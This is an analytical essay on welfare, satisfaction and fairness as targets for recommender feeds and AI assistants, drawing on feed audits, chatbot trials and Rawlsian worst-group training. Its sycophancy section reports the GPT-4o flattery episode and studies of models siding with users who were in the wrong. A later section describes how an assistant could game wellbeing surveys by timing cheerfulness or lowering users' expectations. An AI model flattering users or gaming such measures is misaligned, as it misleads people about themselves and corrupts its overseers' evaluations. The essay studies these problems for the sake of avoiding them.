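The third feed was an exploratory simulation that drew on only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected half of them. With more tweets to choose from, people might have welcomed polite posts from opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than the average Twitter user. But later work on the same platform points in a similar direction. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes research by Ziv Epstein and co-authors, who found that X's feed prioritized engagement and showed more rage-inducing posts to self-described Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear.

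Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Asked to design a feed for an imaginary person, the participants put accuracy and diversity first but kept some entertaining posts. They found these feeds more satisfying than one built to maximise engagement. The study excluded people whose engagement matched their stated preferences, so it can't show how common the gap is.

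### Changing the ranking for six months

An audit compares feeds at one moment, but people's reactions could change as they get used to a new ranking. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 US presidential election. The experiment ran for six months. Participants installed a browser extension that either left their feeds alone or applied one of five new rankings:

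- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- One replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with posts that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
- One added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

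Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap in warmth shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is small, although the US gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year in recent decades.

Daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's own ranking had already held people's attention as well as possible, outsiders trying to reduce polarisation should not have been able to increase the time people spent there. X, at least, may be able to reduce hostility somewhat without losing engagement.

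Participants, however, reported slightly worse experiences. Stray and colleagues asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen content that was bad for the world. An index of their answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Yet adding news also reduced polarisation more than any other ranking did, by 0.044 standard deviations, so a platform trying to reduce polarisation would have a reason to keep the added news even though users' reports would favour dropping it.

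Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing, which they measured with five questions about mood, energy and interest in daily life. This is weak evidence that feeds don't affect wellbeing, because none of the rankings was designed mainly to improve it, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Also, only 3,739 of the about 17,000 people who installed the extension answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

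### Thumbs-up and the flattering chatbot

A chatbot writes its own answers, whereas a feed mostly selects from what other people have written, so training a chatbot for approval can change what it tells people about themselves. One likely result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them without justification.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing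 the release.

OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to several changes it made at once, including changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that feedback from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the shift worse. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so this remains an informed guess by the people who had the data.

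Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The new version did well, though some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the update because users liked it. The company had used approval both to train the model and to check the result, and such a check is unlikely to catch a model that has become too good at winning approval.

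In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that one default personality can't suit them all. It also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over such problems even when user tests look good.

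GPT-4o was an extreme case, but milder sycophancy was widespread. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers on thousands of requests for personal advice. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these cases. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and OpenAI and Anthropic point to recent work on reducing sycophancy, so the exact rates may be out of date.

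Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how flattery affects people. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a supportive or critical chatbot. Those who talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support.

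Participants nevertheless preferred the flattery. In the live chats, they rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. Many described sycophantic models as objective or fair. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted the source less, but the flattery swayed their judgement just as much as it did the other group's.

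These experiments compared support with criticism and had no neutral condition, so part of the effect may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the work. Some participants may have been right, and a chatbot that pushed them to apologise may have given the worse advice. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because other people had already judged the user to be in the wrong, but those judgments reflect the moral views of people on Reddit. All the participants lived in the United States, and nobody followed up to see whether they fell out with anyone.

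There is also evidence besides thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that approval caused the models' sycophancy. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*, quotes a 2024 paper from Anthropic that called sycophancy a general behaviour of AI assistants, "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses." Developers use those judgements to train reward models. Cheng told O'Brien that companies might have to retrain their systems to change which answers the systems favour. A smaller change also helps, since researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that chatbots are less sycophantic when they first turn a user's statement into a question. Cheng's co-author Cinoo Lee suggested a chatbot that acknowledges how the user feels and also asks what the other person might be feeling.

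### A bad proxy or a bad target

A defender of satisfaction can say that none of these companies has really tried welfarism. They tried to maximise clicks, minutes of use and thumbs-up ratings, and they failed by the standard of what people themselves wanted. Most of the social media evidence fits this reading. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self has good preferences that the platform never observes. In the Twitter audit, users' answers to one simple question showed that they didn't want more of the political tweets they were getting. Besbes and colleagues could recover much of the lost utility without asking users anything. If this reading is right, developers should keep satisfaction as the target and find a better signal of it, such as considered ratings or surveys of wellbeing.

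A critic can answer that a system able to influence people can manufacture whatever satisfaction its developer measures. The sycophancy experiments support this view better than any evidence from social media, because participants rated quality and trust after reading a reply or finishing a conversation, not while scrolling on impulse. They still rated the flattering chatbot higher, so a developer who replaced clicks with that questionnaire would have rewarded flattery. Comparing participants' ratings with what they intended to do would not have exposed the problem either, because flattery raised both.

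The re-ranked Twitter feeds raise a different problem, because participants wanted a feed that may have been bad for public debate. They wished to see fewer of their opponents' tweets, and the study did not create that wish. Measuring it better would only have helped the feed satisfy it. The unpopular news posts in the experiment by Stray and colleagues suggest the same problem, although the effects there were much smaller.

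The critic's argument is strongest against satisfaction as contentment or as observed choice, and weaker if satisfaction means that a person's preferences are actually met. Someone who wants to keep a friend, and loses the friend because a chatbot advised against apologising, has not got what they wanted, however pleased they were with the advice. Harsanyi's version of the theory would also require knowing what the person would prefer after hearing the friend's side. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether participants would still choose the flattering chatbot after reading the other person's account. If they would, the critic would have a much stronger case. If they changed their minds, the defender would have found a better signal, but one that is much harder to collect than a click.

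## Self-reported wellbeing as a signal for training and evaluating AI products

Someone who defends satisfaction as the objective but no longer trusts clicks or ratings can ask people how their lives are going. A developer could survey users of different versions of a product a few weeks after they used it, and keep the version whose users report better lives. People would still judge their own welfare, as preference autonomy requires, but they would do so after living with the results of an assistant's advice and outside the conversation in which it might have flattered them.

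### What the questionnaires measure

Psychologists have many standard questionnaires for wellbeing, which measure different things:

| Questionnaire | What people report | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Agreement with five statements, such as that their life is close to their ideal | A judgement about life as a whole |
| Positive and Negative Affect Schedule | How strongly they feel each of 20 emotions | Mood, either now or over a recent period |
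| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they feel left out, lack companionship and so on | Whether their relationships fall short of what they want |
| PHQ-2 | How often they have felt down or lost interest in things over the past two weeks | Possible signs of depression |

A life satisfaction scale comes closest to measuring whether people's preferences are met, because people compare their lives with their own ideals. Scales of affect, meaning mood and emotion, come closer to measuring contentment. The parent of a newborn, for example, may feel exhausted most of the day and still think that life is going well. Researchers often track feelings by sending people a few short questions every day, so that the answers depend less on memory. Loneliness scales are narrower than either kind, and someone with two close friends may be less lonely than someone with a busy social schedule.

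A company that wants a single wellbeing score has to combine several measures. The PERMA Profiler, for example, covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, so someone has to decide how much a gain in meaning counts against a loss of positive emotion. Statistical methods can supply weights by finding which answers tend to rise and fall together, but those weights don't show which parts of wellbeing matter most to people.

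### An opt-in mode for long-term wellbeing

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, call on companies to train and test at least one widely available mode for users' long-term wellbeing. The mode would be opt-in, for people who want help with relationships, habits or hard decisions. They accept ordinary preference training for coding or summaries, because users can usually tell at once whether the answer is good. They define wellbeing broadly, to include progress towards goals, better relationships and fewer regrets as well as mood.

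A company that builds such a mode has to choose when to measure wellbeing, whose wellbeing to count and how the assistant should behave. Anderson and colleagues argue that current training already settles all three by default, because it measures approval at the end of each reply, counts only the current user and has the assistant comply unless a safety rule applies.

On timing, they give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. Telling the person not to overthink it may be a good answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the person from facing the situation, yet people may still prefer it every time single replies are compared. They would therefore measure regret, clarity and progress days or weeks later. Anthropic has found some support for asking later. Users tended to give favourable ratings at the time to conversations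 that could weaken their control over their own lives, but poor ratings once they seemed to have acted on those conversations.

To address whose wellbeing to count, Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people and check whether the assistant agrees more with some groups of users than others. They would also let users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks problems through or a coach that challenges them. If a user wants to quit a job, the concierge might write a resignation letter, while the coach might ask about savings. The coach would have to justify its objections briefly by citing evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

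Critics may call this paternalistic. The researchers reply that users choose the mode and can leave it, but concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, opting in lets the reflective self decide before the impulsive self gets involved. But people who most need a coach may be the least likely to opt in.

Anderson and colleagues argue that instructing an existing model to act as a coach is no substitute for new training, because a model trained for approval will keep deviating from such instructions.

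### One survey answer for hundreds of replies

Suppose someone sends an assistant 20 messages a day for 20 days and then fills in a wellbeing survey. The developer gets one answer for 400 replies, and that answer also reflects the person's job, health, family and sleep. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which actions led to a delayed result.

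The effect of a new version of an assistant on self-reported wellbeing is much easier to detect than the effect of a single reply. A researcher needs about 16/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If a new version raises wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, the developer needs about 6,400 people per version, which is easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users. If the same benefit came in equal parts from 400 replies, each would add only 0.000125 standard deviations, and detecting the effect of one reply would take about a billion people per group.

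Developers can test many replies at once, since a model can learn from what those replies have in common. But if each round of feedback took 20 days, they would get at most 18 rounds a year. A reward model can score a new reply almost immediately, so developers tend to train on that score instead.

Anderson and colleagues describe several ways around the problem. The one that needs the fewest resources is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as whether it helps the user see another person's perspective or live with uncertainty. Researchers would first have to check that these features lead to better outcomes.

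A more expensive option is to train a second model to predict the later survey answer from the conversation so far. The developer can then reward each reply by how much it raises the prediction. Suppose the model predicts a life satisfaction of 6 out of 10 at the start, and a flattering reply raises this to 7. The reply earns 1 point. Three weeks later, the user reports 5.5. If the developer subtracts the last prediction from the real answer, the assistant loses 1.5 points, for a total of −0.5. In general,

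total reward = real answer − first prediction

The predictions in between cancel out, so the assistant gains no reward overall by inflating them. This technique, called potential-based shaping, supplies frequent rewards without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. It works only if the developer keeps collecting real answers. If the developer trained on predictions alone, the flattering reply would still be rewarded.

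The most resource-intensive option is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that left users with less regret or greater clarity. The developer doesn't have to work out how much each reply contributed, but does have to wait for the outcomes.

A developer can also use surveys for evaluation alone. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting there and training on the answers only after researchers have validated them. Companies have already run studies of this kind. MIT Media Lab researchers, working with OpenAI, ran a four-week randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT. The researchers measured self-reported loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. OpenAI concluded that the effects depend on how people choose to use the model and on their personal circumstances.

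### What randomised trials have found

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested whether a chatbot's advice leaves people better off. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned people to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, or to discuss hobbies as a control group. Everyone filled in wellbeing questionnaires before the chat, straight after it and two to three weeks later, and the researchers combined ten scales into one score.

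Of the people who discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6 percent later reported following its advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. More than 60 percent followed the advice even when the stakes were high. But right after the chat, the people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower on wellbeing than the control group. By the follow-up, they scored 0.02 points lower, with a plausible range from 0.07 below the control group to 0.04 above it. The advice therefore had no detectable lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies, and any benefit the trial missed was probably small.

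Averages could hide a minority whom the advice harmed, so the researchers also looked at two short screening tests for depression and anxiety. About 6 to 8 percent of people got noticeably worse, at much the same rate in every group. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised wellbeing at follow-up by 0.05 compared with giving it none, but these users still did no better than the control group.

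People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. This comparison isn't randomised, because participants chose whether to follow the advice. Those who were ready to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow it and to feel better. The same pattern appeared in the control group, where following a tip about a hobby was associated with at least as large a gain.

Because both groups talked to GPT-4o, the trial can't show whether people would have done better or worse without a chatbot. It also tested only a single conversation, with a filter that removed harmful replies, rather than months of reliance on an assistant.

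Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead had people give up AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI than in the one-day group. This effect is small. A random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if giving up AI made no difference. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Some described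 asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or on broader psychological wellbeing. A company that had measured only these would have concluded that its assistant had no effect on people's lives, and missed the small harm that measuring loneliness would have revealed. Whether a product passes an evaluation can therefore depend on the choice of questionnaire.

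Several features of the experiment could have affected the result. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded people who valued it more. Those who kept to the two-week ban earned $80, while the control group earned $5.71, and the extra money may have slightly improved their mood. People also knew what they were giving up and may have expected to feel more sociable. In the two-week group, 86 percent completed the survey at the end of the ban, compared with 74 percent of the control group. The researchers adjusted for this difference and got similar estimates.

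*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which an AI product seems to have helped students. Some of the 486 participants, from three US colleges, got access to Flourish, an app with a wellbeing chatbot, and the rest went on a waiting list. The chatbot asks how the student feels, talks it over briefly and recommends an activity, such as keeping a journal, going for a walk or complimenting someone. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness fell slightly faster and their sense of belonging grew. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

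Some of these gains were barely statistically significant, so chance may explain a few of them. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and another advises it and owns shares. The students on the waiting list got nothing in place of the app, so part of the benefit may come from receiving attention or expecting to feel better. The advice trial was a harder test because its control group also had a pleasant conversation with a chatbot. This difference may have made Flourish look better in comparison with GPT-4o's advice.

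However, Flourish encourages its users to turn to other people, while participants in the deactivation experiment had been asking ChatGPT things they might otherwise have asked a friend. If this difference explains the different effects on loneliness, a developer could train a general assistant to occasionally suggest that the user ask someone they know.

### Deliberate use among Claude users

Anthropic's evidence on AI use and wellbeing is correlational. The company surveyed 2,192 users of its Claude models in March 2026 and followed up 624 of them in September, according to Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026). It asked how satisfied people were with their lives, how capable they felt, how well they understood themselves and how good their relationships were. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports that how people approached AI was more closely linked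 to wellbeing than how much they used Claude.

Anthropic measured what it calls intentionality, which is whether people use AI deliberately and feel in control of their use. In March, 86 percent said that using AI was a considered choice and 76 percent that they controlled how much they used it, but 38 percent sometimes turned to it out of habit. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the research, reports how strongly intentionality correlated with four measures of wellbeing: self-understanding (0.36), relationships (0.29), felt capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17). Intentionality therefore accounts statistically for about 13 percent of the variation in self-understanding but only 3 percent of the variation in life satisfaction. Time spent on the Claude.ai website, days of use and number of conversations had almost no connection with any of the four measures.

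These figures probably exaggerate how much more strongly wellbeing is linked to deliberate use than to the amount of use, because Anthropic took the amount of use from its own records but intentionality from the same survey as wellbeing. People who rate everything highly will score high on both survey measures, which creates a correlation between them. When Anthropic allowed for this habit, intentionality's links with self-understanding and relationships stayed fairly strong, but those with felt capability and life satisfaction weakened. The questions also overlap somewhat, because people who understand themselves well will probably say that they use AI deliberately.

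The direction of cause is also unclear, as Anthropic acknowledges. Deliberate use may improve people's lives, or people whose lives are going well may find it easier to use AI deliberately. A lonely person, for example, might open a chatbot out of habit because there is nobody to call. The weak link between time spent and wellbeing doesn't show that heavy use is harmless either, since it may help some people and harm others. The weak link is a convenient result for a company that sells access to Claude, and the deactivation experiment gives some reason to doubt it. However, Zhao and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day didn't benefit more from giving it up, although those who had held an account for longer did.

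Among people who answered both of Anthropic's surveys, felt capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. It was the only one of the four measures to change significantly. Their agreement that they kept gaining new knowledge and skills fell the most. Among people aged 18 to 24, felt capability fell by 0.27 points, three times the average drop.

Anthropic had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, so AI may not have caused the drop. Many young people start a new course or job in September, which could make anyone feel less capable, and changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the drop. The deactivation experiment does offer some randomised evidence that using AI makes people feel less capable. Two weeks after the ban ended, people who had gone without AI for longer felt 0.18 standard deviations more competent than the control group. But that difference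 was not present when the ban ended, so it needs confirmation.

Europa Press reports that Anthropic plans to study young adults further and is working on a feature that would let users tell Claude how they want to interact with it. Claude would remember their preferences. The feature resembles the choice of roles that Anderson and colleagues propose, although remembering what people want is easier than training a model on how their lives turn out.

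### Whether the answers mean the same thing

People use wellbeing scales differently. Suppose Dana and Eli have equally good lives and an assistant improves both by the same amount. Dana avoids extreme answers and moves from 5 to 6 out of 10, while Eli moves from 3 to 8. A system that maximised total reported wellbeing would favour people like Eli. Comparing people with their own earlier answers corrects for a general tendency to answer high or low, but not for differences in how much their scores change for the same improvement.

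This matters less when a developer only wants to know which of two versions is better. If the developer assigns users at random, both versions will have about the same mix of people like Dana and people like Eli. It matters much more under maximin, because the developer then has to decide whether Eli, at 3, is really worse off than Dana, at 5.

Comparing averages also treats every step on the scale as worth the same. Suppose all users of version A answer 6, while half the users of version B answer 4 and half answer 9. B has the higher average, 6.5. But if the drop from 6 to 4 is a disaster and the rise from 6 to 9 is only pleasant, A is the better version. A developer can be more confident when one version has a larger share of people above every point on the scale, because its average is then higher however one values the steps.

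Adaptation can distort self-reported satisfaction in two opposite ways. People who have learned to expect little may report high satisfaction, like Chen in the tutoring example. People whose lives have improved may get used to the change, so a survey six months later shows no gain from a better job or a repaired friendship. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence of this second kind of adaptation as a reason not to chase short-lived boosts in mood, but it could also lead a developer to overlook lasting improvements. A defender of self-reports can suggest asking about specific results, such as whether people regret a decision or have made progress towards a goal. Such questions help with the friendship but are less useful for Chen, whose goals may also have shrunk. It may be better to ask what Chen is able to do.

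Even direct questions about ability can mislead when they ask only how capable someone feels. Huxiu reports that Claude users who said they had handed a skill over to AI, or lost one, did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than other users did. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count AI's abilities as part of their own. That may be accurate as long as they still have access to the AI.

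The average score on a survey can also rise because different people answer it. Suppose 900 users rate their lives at 7 and 100 rate theirs at 3, for an average of 6.6. If a new version drives away the unhappy 100, the average among the remaining users rises to 7 even though nobody is better off. The remedy is to survey everyone who started with each version, including those who quit, though some of them won't reply. Even Anthropic, surveying its own users, got replies the second time from only 28 percent of its original sample.

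Most of the effects in these studies are small enough for errors of this kind to matter. Familiarity alone can change how people rate an AI system. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Their ratings of its usefulness and of how close they felt to it changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. A company that compared ratings before and after introducing personalisation might have credited the feature with what was mostly an effect of time. A randomised control group solves this problem. Small effects can still be worth pursuing, because an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations across hundreds of millions of people could add up to a large benefit.

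### Raising the answers without improving lives

Training an assistant on users' answers to wellbeing surveys rewards anything that raises the scores. If the assistant can tell when a survey is due, it could cheer users up the day before. It could also tell users how well they are doing, which is a form of sycophancy rewarded at the next survey instead of right after the reply. Or it could lower their expectations by talking them out of ambitious plans.

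Developers can block the crudest of these methods. They can hold surveys at unpredictable times, have another organisation run them, and hide the dates and questions from the assistant. They can also train on one questionnaire and test with another, and compare the answers with facts that don't depend on mood, such as whether someone found a job or how often they saw friends. These checks need more personal data, which some users will not want to share. Anderson and colleagues accept this concern and would collect as little data as possible, only from people who agree. They add that companies already train on engagement without checking the effects, though this can also shape people's lives.

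Using surveys only for evaluation reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it, because a company that keeps the version with the best survey results is still selecting for high answers. If it tests ten equally good versions on 6,400 people each, the winner will score about 0.02 standard deviations above the average by luck alone, which is two-fifths of the 0.05 benefit the company hoped to find. The company can correct for luck by testing the winner again on new people. But if the winner scored best because it lowered its users' expectations, a second test would not help, because the winner would lower the new users' expectations too.

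Lowering someone's expectations can help them, as when a friend talks them out of an unrealistic plan, and a higher life satisfaction score would then be correct. The same score would be misleading if the plan was realistic and the assistant made it seem out of reach. A defender of satisfaction could try to separate these cases by telling people afterwards how the assistant had influenced them and asking whether they approve. That would bring the survey closer to Harsanyi's informed preferences. But the developer would need to know what the assistant had changed and what the person could have achieved without it, and neither appears in a wellbeing score.

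## The case for distributing resources fairly

A developer who distributes resources doesn't need to know how people feel about their lives or why. Resource theorists hold that institutions owe people a fair share of the means to live as they choose, and that people decide how to use that share. If two people each have a free evening, their shares are equally fair whether they spend it praying or playing cards.

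John Rawls gave this view its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Citizens of a free society disagree about what makes a life good, so Rawls compared their shares of primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan of life. His principles apply in a fixed order. Everyone must first have the same basic liberties. People with the same talent and motivation must then have the same opportunities, whatever class they grew up in. Finally, the difference principle allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible, which is maximin applied to resources.

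In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, a defence of resources as the measure, Thomas Pogge imagines two workers who do the same job equally well for the same hours. Ann enjoys the work, while Sam finds it painful. Someone who wanted to equalise welfare would ideally pay Sam more, whereas a resource theorist would pay them the same, on the view that fairness depends on what each gives and receives. Since Sam's pay doesn't depend on his pain, nobody has to measure it, and he gains nothing by exaggerating it.

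Resource theorists give the same answer when people differ in how much they can do with their income. A worker might complain that, through no fault of their own, they can do less with a given income than a colleague can. The colleague can reply that they aren't at fault either and shouldn't have to pay for the difference. Pogge points out that each complaint assumes the measure it is supposed to justify, so neither can settle the dispute.

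Rawls also thought that measuring capabilities would commit a society to a particular view of the good life. Pogge, who also favors measuring resources, rejects this argument because being well nourished and able to move around is useful for almost any plan of life, while a list of resources could favor one view by including, for example, access to Verdi operas.

A better argument for resources is that the public can check them. Hours and wages are much easier to verify than talent. An employer can see that someone produces $20 worth of goods an hour, but not whether that person could produce $40 or $100 by trying harder. A rule that rewarded people for using more of their talent would require officials to guess how much they had, and give everyone a reason to hide it.

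### Why resources suit software

Much software already distributes countable things, such as job interviews, places in search results or minutes on hold. If one group of callers waits four minutes on average and another waits forty, a regulator can establish this from the phone records without asking callers about their lives. Training an AI also requires a numerical score, which is easier to derive from resources than from a list of freedoms.

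Researchers have extended the idea to accuracy. An accurate speech recogniser resembles a primary good because it serves many ends, from dictating a sermon to dictating a shopping list. But a company can't transfer accuracy between users as it could money. It can only choose a model that makes fewer mistakes for some people and perhaps more for others.

### Training for the worst-served group

Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, where loss is a number that is higher when the model's predictions are worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed minimising the loss of the worst-served group instead, and described this as a direct application of Rawls. If group k makes up a share αₖ of users and has an average loss of Rₖ, the two objectives are:

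average loss = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + … + αₖRₖ

worst-group loss = the largest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ

Suppose a speech recogniser has a majority accent, used by 90 percent of its users, and a minority accent, used by 10 percent. The developer can choose between two models:

| Model | Errors, majority accent | Errors, minority accent | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 10.5% | 15% |

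A developer who minimises average loss chooses A, and one who minimises worst-group loss chooses B. Error rates, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, can show which group is worst off, because zero errors means the same thing for every group. However, a mistake may matter more to some people than to others.

Minimizing average loss can also make a small disparity grow. Hashimoto and colleagues model users who are more likely to quit when the system serves them badly, which leaves less of their data for training the next version. Suppose 900 people with the majority accent and 100 with the minority accent join each month, and each group loses a fraction of its users equal to its error rate. With model A, whose error rates are 5 percent for the majority and 40 percent for the minority, the groups settle at 18,000 and 250 users, so the minority shrinks from 10 percent of users to 1.4 percent. With model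 B, whose error rates are 10 and 15 percent, they settle at 9,000 and about 667, so the minority makes up 6.9 percent. Retraining A on its remaining users would then give the minority even less weight. The company would have little commercial reason to prefer B, because A keeps almost twice as many users in total.

In one simulation, two groups started equal in size and equally well served. Random fluctuations gave one group slightly less weight, and after 500 rounds of retraining on average loss, that group had almost disappeared.

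Companies often don't know which group a user belongs to, so Hashimoto and colleagues designed a method that doesn't need this information. The developer only has to estimate the size of the smallest group worth protecting. Training then ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess for the rest. With a threshold of 1, a loss of 2 counts as 1 and a loss of 4 counts as 9, so training focuses on the people the model serves worst. The researchers proved that this objective sets an upper limit on the loss of any group at least as large as the developer's estimate.

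The limit can be much higher than the real loss. If a well-served group includes a few very hard cases, the method may prioritize them. An attacker may also distort its results by submitting junk data, because unusual speech and nonsense both produce high losses.

To test the method on people, the researchers trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They had 1,000 online workers retype tweets using these systems, then used their answers to simulate how the user base would change. Among workers retyping tweets in African-American English, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70 to 85 percent. Scores for Standard American English fell slightly. The researchers didn't record the workers' dialects, so the results don't show what speakers of African-American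 English would have thought of the systems.

Later researchers have kept the basic idea but disagreed about who counts as worst served. When the developer knows the groups, training on the worst group's loss is called Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares it with minimax regret and relative improvement. Suppose a simple baseline model has a 50 percent error rate for each of two groups. The best possible model for the first group would have an error rate of 10 percent, and the current model has one of 20 percent. For the second group, the figures are 30 and 35 percent. Group DRO treats the second group as worse served because its current error rate is higher. Minimax regret treats the first group as worse served because it is 10 points from its best possible result, while the second is 5 points away. Relative improvement treats them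 equally because each has received three-quarters of the possible improvement over the baseline.

The choice matters when one group's data are inherently hard to predict. Group DRO might keep reducing everyone else's accuracy for tiny gains in that group, while the other two rules account for what is achievable. The original formula is still used, though, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) shows that it is a special case of a more general method when the groups are of equal size.

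Helping the worst-served group doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between groups. A model with error rates of 2 and 15 percent has the same worst-group loss as model B but a wider gap. A variant called minimax Pareto fairness would select it over B, because one group does better and the other does no worse. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, reports mixed evidence on whether worst-group methods also make groups more equal. It describes them as especially useful for people who belong to several groups at once, such as women of a particular nationality, whom a model may serve badly even if it serves women well overall.

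### Sharing exposure among sellers

On a shopping or music site, sellers and creators have a stake in the recommendations too. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) adds the people an item is about, such as a community described in a news article. For sellers and creators, the main resource is exposure, meaning how prominently and how often the system shows their work.

*Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) gives a standard formula for a provider's exposure, which adds up the exposure each of the provider's items gets in every user's list. The developer can then compare the total with a target, such as an equal chance of exposure for every provider.

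Suppose two potters, Fay and Gus, each sell one bowl on a site with 100 shoppers. Each shopper sees both bowls. First place counts as 1 unit of exposure and second place as half a unit. Seventy shoppers prefer Fay's bowl and thirty prefer Gus's.

| Who comes first | Fay's exposure | Gus's exposure | Shoppers who see their favourite first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay, for everyone | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Each shopper's favourite | 85 | 65 | 100 |
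| Each potter, for 50 shoppers | 75 | 75 | 80 |

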